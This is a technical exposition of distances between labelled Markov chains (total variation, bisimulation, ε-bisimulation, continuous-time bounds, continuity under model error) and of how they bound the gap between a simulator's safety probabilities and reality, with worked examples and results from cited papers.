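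*On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) gives a pair of processes for which both distances are positive. In each step, one process emits the letter a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/4, and otherwise switches to emitting c forever. The other process swaps the probabilities of a and b. The event that best separates them is "at least as many a's as b's", and the total variation distance is √2/4. The best step-by-step coupling emits different letters with probability 1/4 and returns to the starting pair of states with probability 1/2, so d = 1/2 · d + 1/4, which gives d = 1/2.

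| Pair of processes | Total variation distance | Bisimulation distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome settled early or late | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin and coin with 5/8 chance of tails | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Letters a and b exchanged | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| Machine without a job, and simulator that never fails | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the smaller distance does not tighten the bound. The event "failure ever" has probability 1 in reality and 0 in the simulator, so any bound that holds for all events must be 1.

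Irrelevant labels can have the same effect. Suppose it rains on half of all days in reality and on 50.01% of days in the simulator, independently from day to day. Over an infinitely long run, the share of rainy days tends to 0.5 with probability 1 in reality and probability 0 in the simulator, where it tends to 0.5001. If the labels record rain, both distances are therefore 1, even though the difference is irrelevant to safety. Merging labels can only lower the distances, so engineers should keep only the labels that the safety property needs. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) takes a related approach by defining a family of distances according to which events count. Total variation is the extreme case in which all events count.

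### Computing the smaller distance

Total variation gives the tighter bound, but the main obstacle to using it is computation, even when both chains are fully known. Chen and Kiefer showed that polynomial time is enough to decide whether the total variation distance is exactly 0, and whether it is exactly 1. Deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, and the distance can be irrational, such as √2/4, even if all the transition probabilities are fractions.

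Kiefer (2018) proved in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* that, for chains that produce finite sequences, no algorithm can always decide whether the total variation distance exceeds a given threshold. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any desired accuracy, but Kiefer showed that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of problems such as logic puzzles. For certification, the undecidability matters less than the difficulty of approximation, since an engineer needs only a good upper bound. The bisimulation distance is such a bound and takes polynomial time to compute.

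Bacci and colleagues move from one distance to the other by coupling blocks of k steps instead of single steps. The coupling can then take account of what each process will do later in the block. For the cracked parts, k = 2 is enough to reduce the distance from 1/2 to 0, because the coupling pairs a real part that fails with one that arrives cracked and fails. Repeatedly doubling k never makes the bound worse, and in the limit the bound reaches the total variation distance. For a fixed k the computation takes polynomial time, but the size of their linear program grows roughly as the number of states to the power 2k + 2. With ten states and k = 8, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ constraints.

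Model checkers use formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe single runs with operators such as "next" and "until". Bacci and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance is the least upper bound on the difference in probability over all LTL formulas. Engineers therefore get no better guarantee by considering only LTL formulas, unless they restrict the logic further. Leaving out "next" gives a distance that ignores how many steps in a row a process shows the same label. This distance is 0 for a simulator that produces events in the right order and with the right probabilities but at the wrong speed, so it bounds the error in the probability of "failure ever" but not of "failure within 1,000 steps".

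### Quantities that can differ widely

The coupling argument needs a quantity with a known maximum, and **expected time to failure** has none. Suppose every real battery lasts exactly 100 steps, while in the simulator 99.9% of batteries last 100 steps and 0.1% last ten million. The distance is 0.001, but the expected lifetime is about 10,100 steps in the simulator and 100 in reality. Capping the lifetime gives a bound, but only on the expected capped lifetime. If any lifetime above 1,000 steps counts as 1,000, the expected values differ by at most 1,000 · 0.001 = 1 step.

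**Conditional probabilities**, which matter for requirements such as "if a pedestrian steps into the road, the car stops", are another exception. Suppose a sensor drops out in one run in a thousand. After a dropout, the simulated robot always recovers and the real one always crashes, but the two are otherwise identical. Again d is 0.001, but the probability of a crash given a dropout is 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality. In general, the probability of A given B can differ by up to d divided by the probability of B. A condition that holds in a fifth of runs raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.005, which may be acceptable. For rare conditions, it makes more sense to start the test from states in which the condition already holds and measure the distance from there.

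**Rare events** satisfy the bound, but it may be too loose to be useful. If a simulated car has a serious failure with probability 0.00001 per trip and d is 0.001, the real probability could be as high as 0.00101. Over a million trips, that means up to 1,010 expected failures, compared with 10 in the simulator. The bound is tight enough to show that the car meets a limit of 0.01 per trip, but not a limit of 0.0001. Certifying a limit this way requires d to be smaller than the limit, so stricter limits require more accurate simulators.

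### Formulas with thresholds

Many requirements are either met or not, such as "the probability of failure is at most 0.01". An arbitrarily small difference between the simulator and the real environment can change whether such a requirement is met. Suppose a machine runs for one step and then either fails or finishes. It fails with probability 0.0099 in the simulator and 0.0101 in reality, so d is 0.0002, but the simulator meets the requirement and the real machine does not. An engineer can deal with this by checking that the simulator's failure probability is below 0.01 by some margin.

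Nested thresholds are more troublesome. The logic PCTL, which PRISM supports, allows one probability requirement inside another:

`P<=0.05 [ F ("working" & P>0.01 [ F "failed" ]) ]`

This formula requires that the machine has at most a 5% chance of ever being in a working state from which it will fail with probability above 0.01. The outer probability is 0 for the simulated machine, which is never in such a state, and 1 for the real machine, which starts in one. This is the largest possible difference, even though the distance is only 0.0002. Checking the simulator's outer probability instead of its verdict would therefore give no warning that the real machine violates the formula. This does not contradict the coupling argument, because the formula depends on the probabilities of failure from the states that a run visits as well as on the label sequence.

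D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012) address this in *Robust PCTL Model Checking* by restricting the formulas. They use ε-bisimulation, in which matched states may differ by at most ε in each step's probabilities, and call a formula robust if its thresholds can move by a suitable amount in either direction without changing whether the formula holds. They prove that ε-bisimulation preserves robust formulas. The formula above is not robust at a tolerance of 0.0002, because 0.0099 is too close to 0.01. With an inner threshold of 0.02, the simulator and reality would agree.

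*Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2023) covers all PCTL formulas but gives a weaker conclusion. If a formula holds in one process, it holds in an approximately bisimilar one once its thresholds are relaxed. Relaxing means raising an "at most" limit or lowering an "at least" limit, with the directions reversed under a negation. The extra relaxation grows in proportion to n · ε, where n is the number of steps the formula covers.

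An engineer who needs the original limits to hold in reality can tighten them by the same amount in the simulated test. In the example, tightening the inner threshold from 0.01 to 0.0098 makes the simulated machine correctly fail the test, because the simulator is not accurate enough to show that the real machine meets the requirement.

### What a discounted distance bounds

Published algorithms often compute the discounted distance d_γ, which guarantees less. Let T be the step at which the coupled processes first show different labels. Then d_γ is the smallest average value of γᵀ that any step-by-step coupling achieves, with a value of 0 for runs that never disagree. Under the best coupling, every run that disagrees within k steps contributes at least γᵏ to this average, so

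d_γ ≥ γᵏ · P(T ≤ k).

An event that depends only on the first k steps can turn out differently in the two processes only if T ≤ k. Its probabilities therefore differ by at most

d_γ / γᵏ.

For the machine without a job and its simulator, d_γ is 0.0098 at γ = 0.99. At 100 steps, γᵏ is 0.366, so the bound d_γ/γᵏ is 0.027, while the true difference is 0.010. The bound passes 1 after 460 steps. At 1,000 steps it is about 227, which is vacuous, while the true difference is 0.095.

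A discount factor closer to 1 helps with the longer deadline but hurts with the shorter one.

| Discount factor γ | Distance d_γ | Bound at 100 steps | Bound at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.027 | vacuous |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.247 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| True difference | | 0.010 | 0.095 |

For a deadline of k steps, the best γ for this machine is close to 1 − 1/k. Even with that γ, the bound is about 2.7 times the true difference as long as failure before the deadline is unlikely, because 1/γᵏ is close to e. A distance computed with γ = 0.99 for some other purpose will usually give a much looser bound. No discount factor below 1 gives a bound for "failure ever", because 1/γᵏ grows without limit as k increases.

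A discounted distance directly bounds a discounted cost. If each label has a cost between 0 and 1, and the total weights the cost at step i by (1 − γ)γⁱ, a disagreement that begins at step T can change the total by at most γᵀ. The expected totals of the two systems therefore differ by at most d_γ. This bound is useful for estimating the rewards that reinforcement learning usually optimises, but safety limits rarely discount later crashes.

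Steep discounting also shortens the horizon that distances based on total variation can usefully cover. Banse and colleagues study a weighted sum, over every i, of the total variation distance between the two systems' distributions over the first i labels. The weight shrinks by a factor of m each time i increases by one, where m is the number of different labels. If the sum is δ, the total variation distance over the first k labels is at most mᵏ⁻¹ · δ. With two labels, a δ of one in a million, and a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee covers only the first 14 labels. They note that they use m for convenience. A factor closer to 1 would discount more slowly.

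Bartoletti and colleagues reject exponential discounting because it puts an insecure cryptographic system, one that an attacker can break after a moderate number of steps, at a negligible distance from a secure one. Their objection applies equally to safety tests. Their method instead gives the first n steps full weight and ignores everything after them. They use it to compare an ideal padlock, which nobody can open without the combination, with a real one that an attacker can open by guessing. With unlimited guesses the real padlock is certain to open, just as the real machine is certain to fail, but over a limited number of guesses the two padlocks remain close.

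## Properties with a deadline

A limit on the probability of failure within k steps concerns only the first k transitions, so the simulator needs to behave like the real environment only for that long. An approximate equivalence called ε-bisimulation bounds the difference between their k-step failure probabilities without a discount factor.

### ε-bisimulation

Because closeness is not transitive, ε-bisimulation matches states in pairs instead of sorting them into classes, and one state may have several partners. Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced it in 2008. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, define it as a symmetric relation R that matches every state with itself and in which any two matched states s and t

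- carry the same label, and
- satisfy P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set of states A.

Here R(A) is the set of partners of the states in A. Equivalently, the successors of s and t have a coupling that puts probability at least 1 − ε on matched pairs.

Because the condition covers sets of states, ε limits the total error in a step. If a state has 100 successors and the simulator gets each probability wrong by 0.0001, half of them too high and half too low, the errors in either half add up to 0.005. The machine in the earlier examples has only two possible successors, so ε equals the one-step model error.

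To derive the bound, start a joint run of the simulator and the real environment in matched states. As long as the current states match, the next ones match with probability at least 1 − ε. After k steps they have matched throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Matched states have equal labels, so the two label sequences differ within k steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. By the coupling argument, every event A that depends only on the first k steps satisfies

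|P(X ∈ A) − P(Y ∈ A)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

The bound therefore covers "more than three emergency stops within 1,000 steps" as well as "failure within 1,000 steps". Bian and Abate (2017) proved in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that the bound is tight, meaning no smaller bound holds for all ε-bisimilar chains. Their result also applies to chains with uncountably many states, such as the possible positions of a robot arm.

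The machine is ε-bisimilar to the simulator that never fails, with ε = 0.0001. The table compares the bound to the true difference, both with and without the job from the previous section.

| Deadline in steps | Bound | True difference, no job | True difference, with job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.0099 |
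| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.0099 |

Without the job, the bound is exact at every deadline. At 1,000 steps, the best of the discounted distances calculated earlier gave only 0.247. With the job, the bound is far too high for long deadlines, because it keeps adding error after most runs have ended. The undiscounted distance gives a smaller bound for those deadlines, 0.0099. Both bounds are valid, so an engineer can use whichever is smaller.

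The bound grows almost in proportion to k until it gets close to 1. To keep the error below η over k steps, ε therefore has to be about η/k. The certificate imagined at the start, with η = 0.003 over 1,000 steps, would need an ε of about 0.000003.

### The ε-distance

The ε-distance between two states is the smallest ε for which they are ε-bisimilar. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua, 2011) computes it using network flows. For each pair of states, the algorithm sends probability from the successors of one to the matched successors of the other. If less than 1 − ε can get through, it removes the pair and checks the remaining pairs again. The running time is polynomial, but Spork and colleagues give an upper bound on it proportional to the seventh power of the number of states, which is about 3 × 10³⁰ for the board game's 22,500 states. As with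 couplings, a single valid matching is enough for an upper bound on the distance, and such a matching can often be found by hand.

Desharnais and Sokolova (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, showed that the ε-distance also has a fixed-point equation. In place of Kantorovich's average cost, it uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between probability distributions. This is the smallest number r (or the limit of such numbers) for which every set A satisfies

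μ(A) ≤ ν(Aᵣ) + r and ν(A) ≤ μ(Aᵣ) + r,

where Aᵣ contains all states less than r away from A. The number r limits both how far apart two states may be and still count as matched, and how much probability may remain unmatched. For states with equal labels, the ε-distance is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between their successor distributions, with the ε-distance itself measuring how far apart the successors are.

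For the machine and its simulator, every number from 0.0001 to 1 solves this equation, and the ε-distance is the smallest solution, 0.0001. Desharnais and Sokolova prove that every solution yields valid approximate bisimulations, so any larger solution is still a safe upper bound on the ε-distance. The equation for the undiscounted distance d has only one solution, 1, because d adds up the chances of disagreement from successive steps. Tracol and colleagues point out that the ε-distance does not accumulate differences along a run, so the number of steps k has to be accounted for separately, through the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

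Desharnais and Sokolova illustrate the difference with a communication channel that repeatedly sends a token and receives an acknowledgement. An imperfect channel loses the token with probability ε at each attempt and then stops. Its ε-distance from a perfect channel is ε, which fits the intuition that an implementation with rare faults is close to its specification. The undiscounted distance is 1, as it is for the machine, because the imperfect channel is certain to lose a token eventually.

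They also state that two imperfect channels with loss probabilities ε and γ are |ε − γ| apart in both metrics. This is right for the ε-distance but not for the undiscounted distance d. With loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, two tokens in a row get through with probabilities 0.81 and 0.64, which already differ by more than 0.1. The equation for d is the same as for the two coins, x = 0.1 + 0.8 · x, and gives 0.5. Loss probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002 also give 0.5. A small error in the probability of a rare fault can therefore produce a large undiscounted distance, even when both channels have the fault.

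The ε-distance can also be larger than the undiscounted distance, because one badly modelled state can raise it, and so loosen the k-step bound, even if the system rarely visits that state. Suppose a vehicle meets a storm on a tenth of its trips, and in a storm the real vehicle crashes with probability 0.1, while the simulated one never does. The crash probabilities differ by 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, which is also the undiscounted distance. But the ε-distance is 0.1, because a matching must either pair the two storm states, whose crash probabilities differ by 0.1, or leave the storm unmatched, which has probability 0.1. If a trip takes two steps, the k-step bound is 0.19, nineteen times the true difference.

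### Continuous time

In a continuous-time Markov chain, each state s has an exit rate E(s). The process leaves s within time t of entering it with probability 1 − exp(−E(s) · t), so it stays for 1/E(s) on average. It then moves to its next state according to transition probabilities, as in a discrete-time chain. A simulator can therefore have the wrong transition probabilities, the wrong exit rates, or both.

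An older notion, quasi-lumpability, multiplies the exit rate by the transition probability and sets a single tolerance for the product. In an example from Spork and colleagues, a tolerance that allows one rate to change from 10 to 11, which hardly affects the chance of reaching the goal in time, also allows another state's probability of moving to the goal to fall from 1/2 to 1/21. They therefore propose separate tolerances for probabilities and rates. Two matched states must have the same label, meet the ε-condition on their transition probabilities, and have exit rates that differ by a factor of at most e^ρ (they write δ for ρ). The rate tolerance is relative because an absolute tolerance of 0.1 would allow a 10% error in a rate of 1 but only a 0.1% error in a rate of 100.

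Uniformisation reduces the continuous-time problem to the discrete-time one. It uses a clock that ticks at random times, on average q times per unit of time, where q is at least as large as every exit rate. At each tick, a process in state s makes a transition with probability E(s)/q, where E(s) is the exit rate of s, and otherwise stays where it is. The process stays in a state with a low exit rate through most ticks, and its probabilities are the same as before.

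If two chains are approximately bisimilar with tolerances ε and ρ, Spork and colleagues show that their error per tick is at most

τ = e^ρ(1 + ε) − 1,

which is close to ε + ρ when both are small. With N ticks before the deadline, the failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − τ)ᴺ. The number of ticks has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, and the average value of (1 − τ)ᴺ is then exp(−qtτ). The probabilities of failure before time t therefore differ by at most

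1 − exp(−qt(e^ρ(1 + ε) − 1)).

For example, suppose a machine alternates between loading and cutting. It makes one transition per minute on average and fails with probability 0.0001 at each one. A simulator that makes transitions at the same average rate but never fails has ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0. Over 24 hours, qt is 1,440 and the bound is 1 − exp(−0.144), or 0.134. This equals the true difference in the probability of failure within 24 hours. Spork and colleagues note that the bound is tight in general when ρ = 0.

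The tolerances are strict. For qt = 1,000 and an allowed difference of 0.01, a simulator with perfect speed needs

ε ≤ −ln(0.99)/1,000 ≈ 0.00001.

If only the speed is wrong, ρ must also be at most about 0.00001, a speed error of no more than 0.001%. The fastest state determines q, even if the process is rarely in it. For a controller that updates 100 times a second, an hour has 360,000 ticks, and ε must be below 0.00000003.

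Spork and colleagues extend the bound to limits on a quantity that accumulates over time, such as "failure before the robot has used 500 kilojoules". If matched states use energy at the same rate, dividing each state's exit rate by its rate of energy use measures the run in energy instead of time, and the same formula then applies.

### When only the speed is wrong

Suppose the simulated machine now fails with the correct probability at each transition but runs about 10.5% too fast, so ρ = 0.1. For a deadline of 24 hours, the bound is practically 1, while the true difference is 0.013. As the deadline lengthens, the true difference peaks at 0.037 at about six and a half days, then falls towards 0 because both machines eventually fail.

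Spork and colleagues attribute the gap to the bound's assumption that the largest possible error occurs at every tick. The bound does not account for the many runs that have already ended. It also counts a simulated run slightly ahead of the real one as a mismatch, even though both visit the same states in the same order.

A better coupling gives both processes the same sequence of states and makes each wait c = e^ρ times as long in the slower process. If the slower process fails at time T, the faster one fails at T/c. Only the faster process has failed by the deadline t when t < T ≤ ct, so the two probabilities of failing by t differ by the probability that T falls in this short interval.

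Spork and colleagues calculate it from the number of transitions before failure. For a chain in which every state has the same exit rate, the difference is

Σₙ pₙ · Dₙ(t),

where pₙ is the probability that failure comes at exactly the n-th transition and Dₙ(t) is the difference for an "Erlang chain", in which the process passes through n identical stages and then fails. They also find the number of stages that is worst for a given deadline, and this gives a bound that depends only on the exit rate, the deadline and ρ.

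The sharper bound allows much larger speed errors. When ρ is small, the bound is close to ρ · √(qt/2π), so it grows with the square root of the expected number of steps. The total time for many steps varies randomly from run to run, and a small speed error is hard to detect against that variation. The following table gives the largest allowed error for a difference of 0.01.

| Expected steps qt | Transition error ε, with perfect speed | Speed error ρ, general bound | Speed error ρ, Erlang bound |
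|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000025 |

The Erlang bound still approaches 1 for very long deadlines, while the true difference goes to 0. A third bound also goes to 0. It uses the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, which determines how quickly runs end. But a large constant makes this bound loose for short deadlines, and the matrix calculations require a lot of computation and are numerically unstable. Spork and colleagues themselves call the practical applicability of these eigenvalue bounds "questionable".

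An engineer who trusts the simulator's transition probabilities can avoid most of this work. If every exit rate is correct to within a factor of c, the same coupling shows that the real time to failure is between T/c and cT, where T is now the simulated time to failure. The real probability of failure before t is then at most the simulated probability of failure before ct. For example, if c is 1.105, running the simulated test 10.5% longer is enough to account for the error in the rates.

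When both kinds of error are present, Spork and colleagues handle them separately by constructing an intermediate chain that differs from the first only in its transition probabilities and from the second only in its speed. The total difference is at most the sum of the two bounds. For qt = 1,000 and an allowed difference of 0.01, an even split gives an ε of 0.000005 and a ρ of about 0.0004, so the transition probabilities are much harder to get right than the speed.

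### Waiting times that are not exponential

The waiting times in a continuous-time Markov chain are exponentially distributed, so the time the process has already spent in a state doesn't affect how soon it will leave. In such a model, a bearing that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next minute than a new one. Wear, timeouts and scheduled inspections all violate this assumption.

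Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden (2006), in *Approximate Reasoning for Real-Time Probabilistic Processes*, defined a metric for generalised semi-Markov processes, in which each of several competing events has its own clock. The first clock to run out determines which event occurs. New clocks can have starting values drawn from any continuous distribution, and the others keep their readings. Future behaviour depends on those readings, so the metric compares states together with their clocks.

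The metric compares whole timed runs. Two runs are within r of each other if every moment in either run has a counterpart in the other that is at most r earlier or later and whose state is within r of the state at that moment. The metric takes the average gap between the runs, under the coupling that makes this average smallest, and multiplies it by a discount factor below 1.

A short delay therefore produces only a small distance, which is sensible for most purposes but a problem for properties with a deadline. If nearly all real machines fail just before 100 hours and nearly all simulated ones fail just after, the distance is small, but the probability of failure before 100 hours is close to 1 for the real machines and close to 0 for the simulated ones.

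Gupta and colleagues use the metric to show that several quantities are continuous, including the expected time until a label appears and the expected reward accumulated by a fixed time. They give an explicit constant only for the expected time, which they say differs by at most 2r if the distance is below r. They argue that the label appears at nearly the same time in two runs that are close, but they leave out the few runs that are far apart. The batteries from the previous section are a counterexample, since their expected lifetimes could differ by 10,000 steps with a distance of at most 0.001. The 2r bound can hold only if lifetimes have a suitable maximum.

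Allowing the simulator a later deadline gives a bound. If the average gap between the coupled runs is w, they are at least r apart with probability at most w/r. So for any r below 1, the real probability of failure before t is at most the simulated probability of failure before t + r, plus w/r. But w covers the entire run. For the machine and the simulator that never fails, w is 1, so the bound is vacuous even for a deadline of one minute. The discount factor does not help, because it multiplies the whole gap instead of reducing the weight of later times. Gupta and colleagues prove that all discount factors below 1 give the same notion of convergence, which is enough for continuity, but a certificate needs a numerical bound.

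Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, in *On the Total Variation Distance of Semi-Markov Chains*, proved an exact result for a simpler class of processes. In a semi-Markov chain, the waiting time in each state can have any distribution, but once the chain enters a new state, its future doesn't depend on what came before. The total variation distance between two such chains equals the largest difference in probability over all formulas of metric temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every alarm leads to a shutdown within five seconds". It also equals the largest difference over all properties that timed automata (finite-state machines with clocks) can recognise, so it bounds the difference for every timed requirement of either kind.

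Computing that number exactly is NP-hard, according to *Topologies of Stochastic Markov Models* (2014), which also bounds it from above with a bisimulation distance based on Kantorovich's metric. The 2015 conference version of the semi-Markov paper gives an algorithm that approximates the total variation distance to any precision. Even the exact value can be too loose a bound for a single deadline, because it includes events that take unlimited time to observe. If a machine alternates between loading and cutting forever, any speed error in the simulator makes the distance 1, just as a tiny error in the frequency of rain did.

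## Long-run properties and the effect of small model errors

When a property has a deadline, the bounds shrink smoothly as the simulator improves, and halving ε roughly halves kε. Without a deadline, an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can move the undiscounted distance d from 0 to 1. *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes* (Jaeger, Mao and colleagues, 2014) examines this discontinuity. It is a problem for learned simulators because the probabilities in a model fitted to data are nearly always slightly wrong.

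### A missing transition and a biased coin

In their 2025 paper, Fatmi and colleagues give two examples in which the distance jumps from 0 to 1. The first compares a coin that always lands heads with a coin that lands tails with probability ε on each toss, where tossing stops after the first tails. The always-heads coin corresponds to the simulator, which lacks the machine's transition to failure. The second example compares a fair coin with a coin that lands tails with probability 1/2 + ε, and both are tossed forever. Under any coupling, the two coins land differently with probability at least ε on each toss, so they are certain to disagree eventually, and the distance is 1.

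The two errors have very different consequences for safety. The missing transition changes the probability of ever failing from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1 is appropriate. The bias changes the long-run frequency of tails from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. If tails stood for an unsafe state from which the system recovers, the simulated frequency of that state would be off by only ε.

The distance between the coins is 1, as it was with the slightly wrong frequency of rain, but a different event distinguishes them. Fatmi and colleagues add a point for each tails and subtract one for each heads. The score swings between ever higher and ever lower values with the fair coin, but goes to infinity with the biased one. The event "the score goes to infinity" therefore has probability 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the biased coin, which makes the distance 1.

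The two errors also take very different amounts of time to become noticeable. The table uses ε = 0.0001 and, for the coins, gives the largest difference in probability over all events that depend on the first k tosses.

| Steps k | Missing transition: difference in probability of failure | Biased coin: largest difference for any event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 0.008 |
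| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.683 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

In k tosses, the bias adds kε tails on average, but the number of tails varies by about √k/2 from run to run, so the bias is hard to detect until k is large. The k-step bound from ε-bisimulation does not reflect this variation, and at 1,000 steps it is 0.095 for both errors.

### Why another distance does not solve the problem

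Jaeger and colleagues wanted a distance between models to meet two requirements. As a fitted model's probabilities approach the true ones, its distance from the true model should go to 0. A small distance should also guarantee a small difference in the probability of each property. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A distance that is always 0 meets the first, and a distance that is 1 between any two different models meets the second.

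If the fitted model may lack a transition, no distance can meet both requirements. The distance between the machine and its simulator would have to go to 0 with ε, even though their probabilities of ever failing still differ by 1. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require convergence only for fitted models with exactly the same possible transitions as the true model.

Even then, the undiscounted distance does not converge, as in the coin example. The discounted distance converges but does not bound the probability that a failure ever occurs.

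Jaeger and colleagues also prove that no distance can both converge and give a single guarantee for all formulas with a finite time horizon. In the coin example, suppose that a distance below some δ guaranteed that the probability of every such formula differed by at most 0.1. If the distance converges, some slightly biased coin is within δ of the fair one. But over enough tosses, the share of tails is almost certain to be below 1/2 + ε/2 for the fair coin and above it for the biased one. A formula for the share being below 1/2 + ε/2 then has a probability near 1 for the fair coin and near 0 for the biased one, which contradicts the guarantee.

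A distance can meet both requirements if its guarantee may vary from formula to formula. Jaeger and colleagues construct one by giving every LTL formula a positive weight and taking the weighted average of the differences in probability between the two models. The probabilities of a formula with weight α then differ by at most the distance divided by α. They acknowledge that the distance depends heavily on the weights. An engineer concerned with a single safety property would want to put nearly all the weight on it, and the distance would then nearly equal the difference in that property's probability, which is the unknown quantity the certificate has to bound.

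The construction implies that the probability of every LTL formula, including "failure ever", changes continuously with the transition probabilities, as long as the set of possible transitions is right. If the simulated machine failed with probability 0.0002 per step instead of 0.0001, both machines would still be certain to fail eventually. Including a failure transition that may not exist is therefore safer than leaving it out. Jaeger and colleagues similarly point out that a model that violates a safety property with probability 0.00001 can safely stand in for a process that never violates it, but not the other way round.

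### Robust bisimilarity

Fatmi and colleagues asked when the undiscounted distance can be trusted despite slightly wrong probabilities and possibly missing transitions. They call two states robustly bisimilar if some step-by-step coupling brings the two runs to the same state with probability 1. Once the runs have merged, they can take the same transitions forever, so a small error in those transitions does no harm because it affects both runs equally.

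Two fair coins tossed until they land tails are robustly bisimilar because both runs end in the same state. Two fair coins tossed forever, each with its own states, are bisimilar, but their runs never reach a common state. The same is true of two separate machines that never fail.

The 2025 paper proved that the distance between robustly bisimilar states stays small after any small enough change in the transition probabilities. In 2026, Fatmi and colleagues proved the converse and extended the criterion to states that are not bisimilar. The distance d(s, t) between states s and t is continuous exactly when some coupling makes the runs from s and t merge with probability 1 − d(s, t).

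The machine with a job meets this criterion if its real and simulated runs end in the same "finished" state. At each step, the two runs finish together with probability 0.01 and diverge with probability 0.0001. The probability that they finish together before diverging is therefore 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.9901, so the distance is about 0.0099.

The proof has three parts.

1. The probability of merging is never above 1 − d. Merged runs can stay together, so a higher probability of merging would make the probability of ever disagreeing lower than d, which is already the minimum.
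2. If the probability of merging equals 1 − d, practically every run either merges or disagrees, and nearly all of them do so within some fixed number of steps. A small enough change in the transition probabilities has little effect over that many steps, so the distance changes only slightly.
3. If every coupling merges with a probability below 1 − d, then even under the best coupling some runs continue forever without merging or disagreeing. They pass through pairs of different but bisimilar states. Fatmi and colleagues number the states and shift a small probability in each one towards a state with a different label, in proportion to the state's number. No two states change by the same amount, so every such pair now has some chance of disagreeing. Runs that stay among these pairs face this chance again and again. The total probability of disagreement therefore does not go to 0 as the shift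 gets smaller.

In one of their examples, such a change raises the distance of a bisimilar pair from 0 to 1/4, and the distance of a pair that can lead to it from 1/4 to 3/8.

Small enough changes to a given chain can make the distance jump up but never down, but a distance computed from slightly wrong probabilities can be far off in either direction. Suppose two coins are tossed forever. If both are fair but the model gives one a slight bias, the computed distance is 1 and the true distance is 0. If one is slightly biased but the model treats both as fair, the computed distance is 0 and the true distance is 1. Underestimating the distance is the dangerous error for certification, and it can't be detected from the computed distance alone. For example, Fatmi and colleagues describe a state s at a distance of 0.05 from each of two other states, t and u. As the size of the error grows from 0,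 the distance to t rises in proportion, while the distance to u jumps to 1.

If the simulator and the real environment are modelled as two chains with no common state, their runs can never merge, so by this criterion the distance is discontinuous unless it is already 1. An engineer can treat a state as common only if no later error can separate the runs, for example because the test ends there. This holds for a delivery that ends on arrival, but not for a server that runs indefinitely.

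### Testing for continuity

Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for continuity. It first computes all distances and marks every pair of states that is bisimilar but not robustly so. It then marks any other pair with equal labels and a positive distance if every optimal coupling of the pair's successors puts some probability on an already marked pair. It repeats this step until it finds no new pairs to mark. The distance is continuous at all pairs that remain unmarked.

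Each check is a flow problem. The algorithm tries to send one unit of probability from the successors of s to the successors of t, using only unmarked pairs. If it can send the whole unit so that the average distance between paired successors, weighted by the probability sent, is d(s, t), then some optimal coupling avoids the marked pairs. With m states, there are at most m² rounds, each with at most m² checks.

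Fatmi and colleagues added the test to PRISM and ran it on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the models in which they found discontinuities.

| Model | States | Seconds to compute distances | Seconds to test continuity | Pairs with continuous distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer protocol (brp), property p1 | 89–143 | 17–156 | 16–253 | 23–35% |
| File-transfer protocol (brp), property p4 | 89–173 | 2–41 | 2–38 | 8–16% |
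| Anonymous communication (crowds) | 77 | 127 | 8 | 17% |
| Synchronising oscillators | 57 | 5 | 0.002 | 95% |

The percentages include pairs at distance 1, which are always continuous because the distance cannot rise further. For the file-transfer protocol, the figure for continuous pairs with a distance below 1 is only 1.6% to 6.5%. Several other models, including a leader-election protocol, had no discontinuities. The percentages show that discontinuity is common in some ordinary models, but they don't indicate how often a comparison between a simulator and reality would be discontinuous, because they cover all pairs of states within a model, most of which nobody would need to compare.

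Testing only for robust bisimilarity does not require computing the distances, so it works for larger models. In the 2025 experiments, a model with 111,294 states took about 49 minutes, while 152 of 170 models took less than a minute and ten ran out of memory. Merging bisimilar states reduces one version of the file-transfer protocol from 5,192 states to 16, but merging only robustly bisimilar states reduces it to 2,765. Most of the reduction therefore depends on the transition probabilities being exactly right.

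### The size of the jump

The test shows whether the distance can jump but not how far, and Fatmi and colleagues left a bound on the jump to future work. In a follow-up, *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study when two states remain exactly bisimilar for every choice of probabilities on the existing transitions. This clarifies which errors matter when the set of possible transitions is known, but it does not bound the jump.

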